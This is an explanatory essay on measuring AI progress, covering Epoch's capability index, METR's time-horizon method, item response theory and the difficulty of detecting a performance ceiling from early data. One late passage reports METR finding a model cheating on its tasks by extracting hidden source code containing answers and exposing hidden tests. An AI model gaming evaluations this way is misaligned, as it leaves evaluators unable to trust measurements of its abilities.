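which gives every model exactly the same score on every benchmark as before. One could equally use J = 1 − e^(−C) and rewrite the formula to match. The table applies both changes to the original paper's capability values.

| Model | C | K = e^C | J = 1 − e^(−C) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 8.1 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 14.2 | 0.93 |

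The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger in C than the previous step, about twice as large in K, and about a third smaller in J. If C kept rising by the same amount every year, K would grow exponentially and J would approach an asymptote at 1. No benchmark score could show which of the three is the true measure of capability.

C is special only because every benchmark's scores, plotted against C, follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifts and stretches. Real benchmarks fit this shape only approximately. Multiple-choice tests start above 0% because models can guess, and faulty answer keys keep scores below 100%. There is also no obvious reason why a mathematics test and a test of office work should have curves of the same shape.

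Making stronger assumptions would produce more meaningful intervals. The Rasch model, a simpler form of item response theory, gives every question the same slope. With that slope set to 1, the log-odds of success are C − D. The difference between models A and B on any question is therefore

(C_A − D) − (C_B − D) = C_A − C_B.

The difficulty cancels out, so one extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7, on every question. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since a given lead in points implies the same odds against any opponent. The ECI lacks this property because its slopes vary between benchmarks. An extra point raises the log-odds about 2.6 times as much on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

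Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only success at answering questions. The same kind of limit hardly matters for chess ratings, because being good at chess mostly means winning games. But a model that beats another in 999 out of 1,000 coding contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at software engineering, and engineering ability could rise faster or slower than the contest score.

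Mokken scaling makes weaker assumptions. It requires only that more capable systems do better on each item, and leaves the shape of the curve open. That is much easier to believe, but it gives only the order of the models. Lewis argues that the ECI falls between Rasch and Mokken scaling, because it has too many slopes for the Rasch guarantee but still relies on a fixed curve for its intervals.

### Tests that follow the models

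People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time, and they retire benchmarks that no longer do this. The index therefore depends on which benchmarks people build, as well as on what the models can do. If progress slowed but new benchmarks became more sensitive, so that a small improvement in capability produced a large rise in score, the scores would keep climbing at their old pace.

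Item response theory should correct for this, because it gives more sensitive benchmarks steeper slopes. The correction is reliable only if the assumed curve is right for both old and new benchmarks. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical penalty that pulls the slopes together.

The content of the tests changed as well. Many of the new benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models do best. This could weight the index towards the strengths of the newest models and make their progress look faster. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, around when both the models and the tests were changing. Lewis suggests that the tests may explain some of the acceleration, and notes that WeirdML, whose slope is low, doesn't show it. He considers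 the evidence far from conclusive, and reasoning models may simply have been a big advance.

Randomly removing benchmarks, as the paper does, can't settle this, because a random selection has, on average, the same mix of subjects as the full set. A better check would hold the subjects fixed over time or give old models the new tests.

The same mechanism could produce a false plateau. If benchmark makers turned from mathematics to skills that improve more slowly, the axis would tilt towards those skills, and the index might flatten even if models kept improving at mathematics at the same pace.

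Schools have a similar problem when they measure children's progress over many years with a different test for each age. Depending on how statisticians link the tests, children's progress seems either to speed up or to slow down as they get older. Those statisticians may have hundreds of questions and thousands of children to work with, whereas the ECI uses a few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models.

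*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reference point that doesn't move with each new model. It criticises scales derived from a population of AI models as volatile, and instead ties the demand scales of Zhou and colleagues to human performance. If a fraction p of the world's people could answer a question, its level is −log_B(p). With a base B of 10, one person in ten could answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred at level 2.

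This gives each step a definition that benchmark makers can't change by writing new tests. But few tests have been given to anything close to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to extrapolate from groups such as schoolchildren in international assessments. Equal steps in rarity also need not be equal steps in ability. The scale ends at about level 9.9, the level of a question that only one of the roughly eight billion people alive can answer. The level is undefined for questions that nobody can answer, which is where measurement would matter most for an asymptote claim.

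### Epoch's position and an outside check

Epoch AI makes more modest claims for its index than many users do. Its *FAQ* calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other measures people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch also says that the slope of the trend has no meaning on its own, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

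This answers part of the criticism, since nobody has to believe that economic value or research ability rises in proportion to the ECI. The criticism about the link function still applies, because the same models would show a different change in slope on the J scale above.

The best defence of Epoch's unit is probably that it makes other relationships simple, as kelvins do for gases. In the original paper, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and also with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). This is a reason to prefer C to K or J, but there is little evidence for it so far. To isolate the effect of compute, the researchers used three families of four Llama models each, and their estimates of the slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Like Epoch, METR fits logistic curves to its data, so its results are less independent of Epoch's than they might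 seem.

In *Messier*, Krsteski and colleagues checked Epoch's ranking of models against one they made by fitting a Rasch model to the results of individual tasks. For the 74 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation was 0.85 for programming and 0.84 for mathematics. Their ranking hardly changed when they let the slopes vary between tasks.

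This is good evidence that the ECI's ordering doesn't depend on Epoch's choice of data, but the two sets of benchmarks are not fully independent. Six of the 30 in *Messier*, including SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, were also among the 38 in Epoch's original paper. The models also range widely in capability, which makes agreement more likely, since almost any sensible test would rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.

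The result is not evidence about the intervals. Krsteski and colleagues compared ranks because the two sets of benchmarks differ. C, K and J put the models in the same order, so all three, including the one with an asymptote, would have the same rank correlation of 0.84.

### A flat stretch of the index

If the ECI stopped rising for several years, that would be more informative than a flat score on any single benchmark. A complete stop, unlike a slowdown, would appear whatever unit was used. It would mean new models were no better than old ones at the current mix of tests.

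One would first have to rule out a shortage of hard tests. The index has no maximum, but each benchmark in it does. Epoch treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, which on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of about 178, only four points above the record of 174. If errors in the answer key limited every model to 95% on ARC-AGI, and the index did not correct for this, a perfect model judged on that benchmark alone would appear to have an ECI of about 159.

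Harder benchmarks can prevent this, and Epoch requires every model in the index to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But the newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. When nearly all models score close to zero on a test, their scores give little information about its difficulty, and the original paper warns that its method probably overestimates it.

A short flat stretch could also be noise. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

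If there were enough hard tests, a pause in the growth of training compute would probably not fully explain a lasting flat stretch. The original paper estimates that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 in total. The estimate is rough, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, and finding better methods may depend on experiments that need more compute. Still, a complete stop in progress would suggest a problem with methods as well as compute budgets.

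Individual abilities could keep improving even if the ECI stopped rising. A new model that was better at mathematics and worse at coding could have the same ECI as the last one, and models could make large gains in work that no benchmark covers. One could conclude that progress had stopped across all the tested skills only if the best score for each skill had stopped rising.

If the index's growth merely slowed, say from 14 points a year to 7, that would be much weaker evidence of an asymptote. The change could reflect a real slowdown, different tests, or a link function that compresses differences between the most capable models.

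## Task length as a unit of capability

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index, so it is hard to say what a model with ten more points could do. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in a skilled human's working time, a unit people already understand. Hours also have a true zero. Because there is no longest possible task, it seems the curve could level off only if the models' progress did.

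Thomas Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They chose task length because, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents at the time often had the skills and knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

### From timed humans to a 50% point

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from three collections. SWAA contains single actions that take a person seconds, HCAST contains longer self-contained jobs, and RE-Bench contains research problems that take hours. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

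METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate instead.

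Each model then works on the same tasks as an agent, with tools and a limit on time and tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, after which reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes humans t minutes, α is higher for more able models, and β is how much each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success. At p = 50% the log-odds are zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

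Suppose that the fit gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Then α/β = 7, and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes.

| Task length | log₂ t | Log-odds | Chance of success |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 8 minutes | 3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, which shows how much the number depends on the reliability one asks for.

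An agent with a two-hour horizon typically spends less than two hours on a two-hour task it completes, because the horizon is measured in human time and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

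The human times also depend on which humans METR hires. Its contractors start out knowing little about a project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. If the humans took half as long on every task, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. The choice of humans therefore affects claims about the level a model has reached much more than claims about whether progress is slowing, unless the advantage of knowing a project changes with task length.

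### Values and doubling times

METR (2026) moved to its current suite in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The table compares some of the 50% horizons, in minutes, before and after the change.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Confidence interval, new suite |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
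| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, but the values fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
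| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the period since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

Changing the tasks reversed one conclusion about slowing. With the old suite's values, the horizon rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 26-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so growth per generation slowed. With the new values for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the rises are 23-fold and 61-fold, so growth sped up. Both calculations put GPT-3 at nine seconds. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the change worthwhile because the new suite is better overall.

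In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. Lewis, writing after the correction, gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

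METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether it is from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible function of it:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

The function f is a spline, a smooth curve built from polynomial pieces. It can bend to fit the data but can't decrease, so longer tasks never count as easier. All 26 AIs share one f and one β and differ only in α, so f converts human time into difficulty for AI.

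Model 2, a more elaborate version, uses item response theory, as the ECI does, to give each task its own difficulty, which may lie above or below f. It also accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated runs. If runs were independent, all of an AI's runs on a task would agree in about 60% of cases. They actually agree in 83%, so six runs on one task provide much less information than one run on each of six different tasks.

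Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from curves fitted to the other four. They measured accuracy in 12 ways, using four scoring rules, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures. This was a demanding comparison because their straight-line version, which gave all AIs the same slope, had already beaten METR's original method on 11 of the 12.

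For most individual AIs, the improvement is too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for it comes from pooling them. The improvement is concentrated in AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same curve, so the correction changes the trend's earlier values more than its latest ones.

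The fitted f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. If f were completely flat there, a tiny improvement could take a model from just under a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks to just over it. Its horizon would jump from two minutes to 30, almost four doublings.

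A steep stretch of f would have the opposite effect. Suppose that beyond one day, each doubling of task length added three times as much difficulty as before. A series of models whose α kept rising at the same rate would then gain only a third as many doublings a year, and the trend on the chart would bend as if it were approaching a limit. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect new, longer tasks to follow the straight line. Their method would detect such a change, whereas METR's formula rules it out.

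They recommend two checks before anyone interprets a jump in time horizon. The first, predictiveness, is whether the time a task takes a human predicts an AI's success at all. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of success on three-minute tasks and 47% on 30-minute tasks, while model B has 53% and 50%. B's horizon is ten times as long as A's, but B is only three percentage points more likely to succeed at either length. The second, comparability, is whether multiplying task time by the same factor adds the same difficulty everywhere on the scale.

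Both checks can be done by eye. One chart plots each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, so a range where difficulty doesn't rise with human time appears as a level band of points. Another plots the chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the AIs' release dates. The lines are far apart where human time predicts difficulty well, but those for four and 15 minutes are close together. Human time is a strong predictor across the suite as a whole and a weak one only in this range.

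The checks are narrow because Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, that a single number is enough to describe each AI's ability, and that human time means the same thing on every task.

Their most surprising result came when they took the abilities α from Model 2, without converting them into hours, and rescaled them to match the horizons in METR's plot as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than Model 2's own horizons were.

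This happens because the estimate of α uses an AI's results on all the tasks, so one flat region hardly affects it. METR's log horizon is α/β. In Model 2 it is f⁻¹(α/β), where f⁻¹ converts difficulty back into time. The flat region affects this conversion, which METR in effect leaves out by assuming a straight line. METR's chart is then a good record of ability scores, but the times it assigns to them are somewhat wrong between two and 30 minutes.

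This undermines much of the case for treating hours as a physical unit. The spacing on METR's logarithmic chart comes from a logistic model, as does the ECI's.

### The exponential and the raw score

Lewis reaches a similar conclusion with much simpler arithmetic. He plotted METR's horizons against each model's raw score, the share of tasks it completed, and found that the logarithm of the horizon is close to linear in the score. Each gain of about six percentage points in the score corresponds to a doubling of the horizon.

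The spacing of the tasks can explain that number. METR's tasks range from roughly one second to 30 hours, a span of 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were evenly spread across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would put about 6% of the tasks within reach. The same results can therefore show both a percentage that rises in a straight line and a horizon that grows exponentially.

The exponential is an empirical finding, as Lewis acknowledges. METR timed the humans separately, and models might have failed equally often on long and short tasks, which would have left no trend in hours.

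The relation bends slightly at a score of about 25%, near the point where the short SWAA tasks end and HCAST begins. Scores also start to grow faster over time there. Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration since 2024 comes from this change in tasks. HCAST tasks have many steps, so small gains at each step compound, and the same progress in ability would raise scores faster on HCAST than on SWAA. This is plausible, but the change in tasks coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, and METR's data alone can't easily separate the two effects.

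He mainly objects to treating hours as amounts of capability. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, or about eight points of raw score.

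Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its confidence interval is wide, and on the 80% horizon the step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also exceeds all earlier progress, on both the 50% and 80% horizons. Any exponential has this property, since each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject the idea that capability is linear in hours, and therefore the idea that the chart shows capability growing exponentially.

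He offers another interpretation, that the exponential comes from how long tasks take humans. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's ability. An adult recalls 7 × 8 at once, while a child who hasn't learned the tables has to work it out. A doctoral exam question in mathematics might take the same adult weeks of study. Research on how long people take to answer test questions fits this pattern, with ability acting as a multiplier on time. If this is right, steady improvement in a model's ability would appear as exponential growth in task length.

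The best reply is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so being able to do tasks twice as long could reasonably count as being twice as useful, whatever it implies about intelligence. Lewis thinks this reply helps a little. Hours have a meaning for buyers that ECI points lack.

A time horizon measures the length of a single task, not the total amount of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, although an employer would pay for 1,000 hours of work. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two adds only tasks that take between one and two hours, and their value depends on how common they are. If most paid work consists of short tasks, the horizon could keep doubling while models' usefulness levelled off. Models could also become more useful without a longer horizon, by becoming more reliable on short tasks.

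### Work outside the suite

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model therefore has many time horizons, and one can plateau without the others doing so.

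In some domains, task length does not work as a unit of capability. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success. A person may need an hour to watch a film and a second to answer the question about it, so the task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI and found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of labour-market tasks. A horizon calculated from such data might rise or level off for reasons that have little to do with task length.

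OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a weaker version of the problem in the company's records of its own research. The estimated success rate of agents on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Longer tasks are harder here too, but success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

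Applying METR's formula to the middle of each length group's range gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. That pace is fairly close to METR's, but both horizons are well below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts much more weight on this gap. He argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to score them. METR has long made the second point too. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

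### Where the suite runs out

Task length has no upper limit, but the longest task in METR's suite takes people about 30 hours, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. If a model solved every task, the regression would have no failures from which to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, and any sufficiently long horizon would fit the data. If faulty tasks capped every model's score at, say, 95%, all sufficiently good models would get about the same finite horizon. The chart would then show a plateau, even though its scale has no maximum, because of the same error ceiling that limits percentage scores.

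Near the upper end of the task suite, better performance can even lower a model's measured horizon. In an example from Lewis, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by about 25% when the data are edited so that it passes all the short tasks it had failed. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. Using the same slope for all models should largely prevent this, because extra successes then shift the curve toward longer tasks without tilting it.

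Cheating makes the measurements even less stable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in another it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

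| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

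The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress even at METR's fastest published doubling time. Someone who used only the standard method would have seen 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol four months later, and might have concluded that progress had stopped. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so that judgement isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

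METR has since changed its tests. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five chosen tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

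Longer tasks raise the suite's ceiling, but they make human completion time a less reliable unit. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and relied on estimates for the other 26. Few people will spend weeks on a task just to be timed, so the lengths assigned to the longest tasks will probably depend even more on experts' estimates. If experts underestimate how long tasks take, especially the longest ones, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the true one, and the curve will flatten.

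## Whether a limit can be detected before it is reached

People who ask whether progress has a limit usually want to know before it is reached, so they have to infer the limit from the early part of the curve. This is harder than timing tasks accurately, and even perfect timing would not solve it, because the early part of a logistic curve depends less on the limit than any other part does.

### Why early readings don't fix the ceiling

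Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that after t years it has reached E = 2^t. A logistic curve that starts at the same point and at almost the same pace, but has a ceiling of L, reaches

f = L·E / (L + E − 1).

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
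| 9 | 512 | 487 | 339 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

After five doublings, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 31.0, and the curve with no ceiling has reached 32. After nine, the values are 339 and 512. The difference is now clear, but the lower curve is already a third of the way to its limit and about a year from its inflection point.

A logistic curve that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling falls short of the exponential by almost the same percentage. At 31 both percentages are about 3%, and at 339 both are about 34%. If each reading may be off by 10%, a single reading can't reveal the ceiling until the curve is roughly a tenth of the way up. If it may be off by a factor of two, the curve has to be about halfway up, at its inflection point. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the uncertainty from the choice of tasks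 is often a factor of two in either direction. All models attempt the same tasks, so their horizons probably share some of that error, which would make the ratios between horizons more accurate than the horizons themselves.

More readings help, but how much depends on where they lie on the curve. Three points with no error are enough to find an S-curve, as Crozier notes in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, because the formula has three unknowns (the ceiling, the speed and the date of the inflection point). With noisy readings, the best-fitting curve keeps changing as new data arrive.

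A little noise is enough to make the calculated ceiling unreliable. For example, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has exact values of 2.00, 7.94 and 31.04 in years 1, 3 and 5. The next table gives the ceiling one would calculate from these three readings if the last one were slightly wrong.

| Error in the last reading | Calculated ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| 1% too low | 634 |
| None | 1,000 |
| 1% too high | 2,313 |
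| 2% too high | None; the curve becomes infinite in year 13 |

A 2% error can give the fitted curve a vertical asymptote instead of a horizontal one. If the three readings came from years 8, 10 and 12 instead, when the curve is at 20%, 51% and 80% of its ceiling, a last reading 2% too high would give an estimated ceiling of 1,046. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons for the same reason. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

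*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure how far an estimated ceiling can be from the true one. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) restates the rule with 95% confidence.

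The rule is encouraging if half the curve has passed, but one can't know that without knowing the ceiling. The simulated data also came from logistic curves, whereas a real trend may follow another shape. Modis therefore wants a reason to expect an S-curve before anyone fits one, namely something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. In an epidemic, that resource is people to infect. Nobody has identified the resource for time horizons, although compute and data are candidates.

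Fitting programs also usually put the ceiling too low, and noisy data make this worse, according to Modis, who has carried out more than 15,000 fits. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

The best-known attempt to find a bend in the AI trend is by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper that also goes by the title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

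h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons were in minutes, as METR's data usually are, the typical error was about 5 minutes for this fit and 18 minutes for the exponential.

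Ge and colleagues give two reasons not to read much into that comparison. They measured both errors on the data used for fitting, which favours the more flexible curve, and the sigmoid has three parameters to the exponential's two. The curves were also fitted by minimising different errors. METR minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, while the sigmoid minimised squared error in the horizon itself, the same measure used to compare the two curves.

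The second difference matters because squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. GPT-4's horizon on METR's old suite was 5.4 minutes. A curve that put it at half a minute would be wrong by a factor of more than ten, but would add only 1.6 to the mean squared error of the 15 models. Missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% would add 12.7. If the errors were measured in logarithms instead, the squared error on GPT-4 would be about 600 times the one on GPT-5. The sigmoid is in effect fitted to the last handful of models, and it can be badly wrong about the rest while adding little to the total error.

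Which error to minimise depends on the question. Minutes are reasonable for predicting the next model's horizon in minutes. To find out whether exponential growth is slowing, one needs the growth rate, which is the slope of the logarithm. For a logistic curve with initial growth rate k and ceiling L, it is

growth rate = k·(1 − h/L).

The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, so the curve's logarithm has no inflection point and bends downwards throughout. When the time horizon h is plotted in minutes, the curve has an inflection point where h is half of the limit L. The growth rate there has fallen to half of its initial value k, so the doubling time has doubled. No single logistic curve can produce the shortening in METR's measured doubling times, from 196 days over the whole period since 2019 to 109 days since 2024 on the old suite.

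### The implied ceiling and what came next

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the inflection date that Ge and colleagues found implies a value for the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's measurements for the models released on either side of that date. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, had a time horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

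METR had already measured a higher horizon, 289 minutes on the old suite, for Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the preprint's 15 models. It added the model to its chart on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the date on the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, also gives about five hours as the longest measured horizon in January 2026. The single reading for Claude Opus 4.5 wasn't decisive, because the lower end of METR's interval for the model was 170 minutes on the new suite, below the implied ceiling.

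METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint. Its estimate of the model's horizon, after a statistical correction in March, is 11 hours and 59 minutes. That is 3.5 times the implied ceiling, but the two numbers come from different task suites. The new tasks had raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.3 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

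This reading is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration at the time could have been a statistical artefact. METR found that other reasonable success curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 7.8 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks gives 7 hours and 11 minutes. Both estimates are above 5.3 hours, although the bottom of the interval is not. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, which adds that only five tasks in the suite are that long. Together, these readings make a ceiling of three to five hours very hard to defend.

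METR's original exponential forecast was also too low, though by less than the sigmoid forecast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a doubling time of about seven months. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new suite gives about 390 minutes in February 2026, little more than half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6.

Ge and colleagues wrote that data alone couldn't rule out either kind of growth, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, and they didn't claim that their own ceiling was a forecast. The later readings contradict their curve but not their point about fragility, which applies to that curve too.

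### A fitted ceiling on SWE-bench

A forum user ran into a similar problem when fitting S-curves to percentage scores on four leaderboards. The user was hoping to find the "irreducible error", the share of tasks no model could ever pass. All the curves levelled off below 80%. The user thought an error rate above 20% was clearly too high, and concluded that slowing improvement had made the curves level off too low. Another estimate in the same discussion put the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at only 5% to 10%.

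The fits for SWE-bench Verified were much too low. Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the user was right to doubt that more than 20% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's engineers did find serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks, which means that at least ten points of the 93.9% must come from those tasks. One can't distinguish a slowdown in the models from an error ceiling using the scores alone, since both flatten the same part of the curve.

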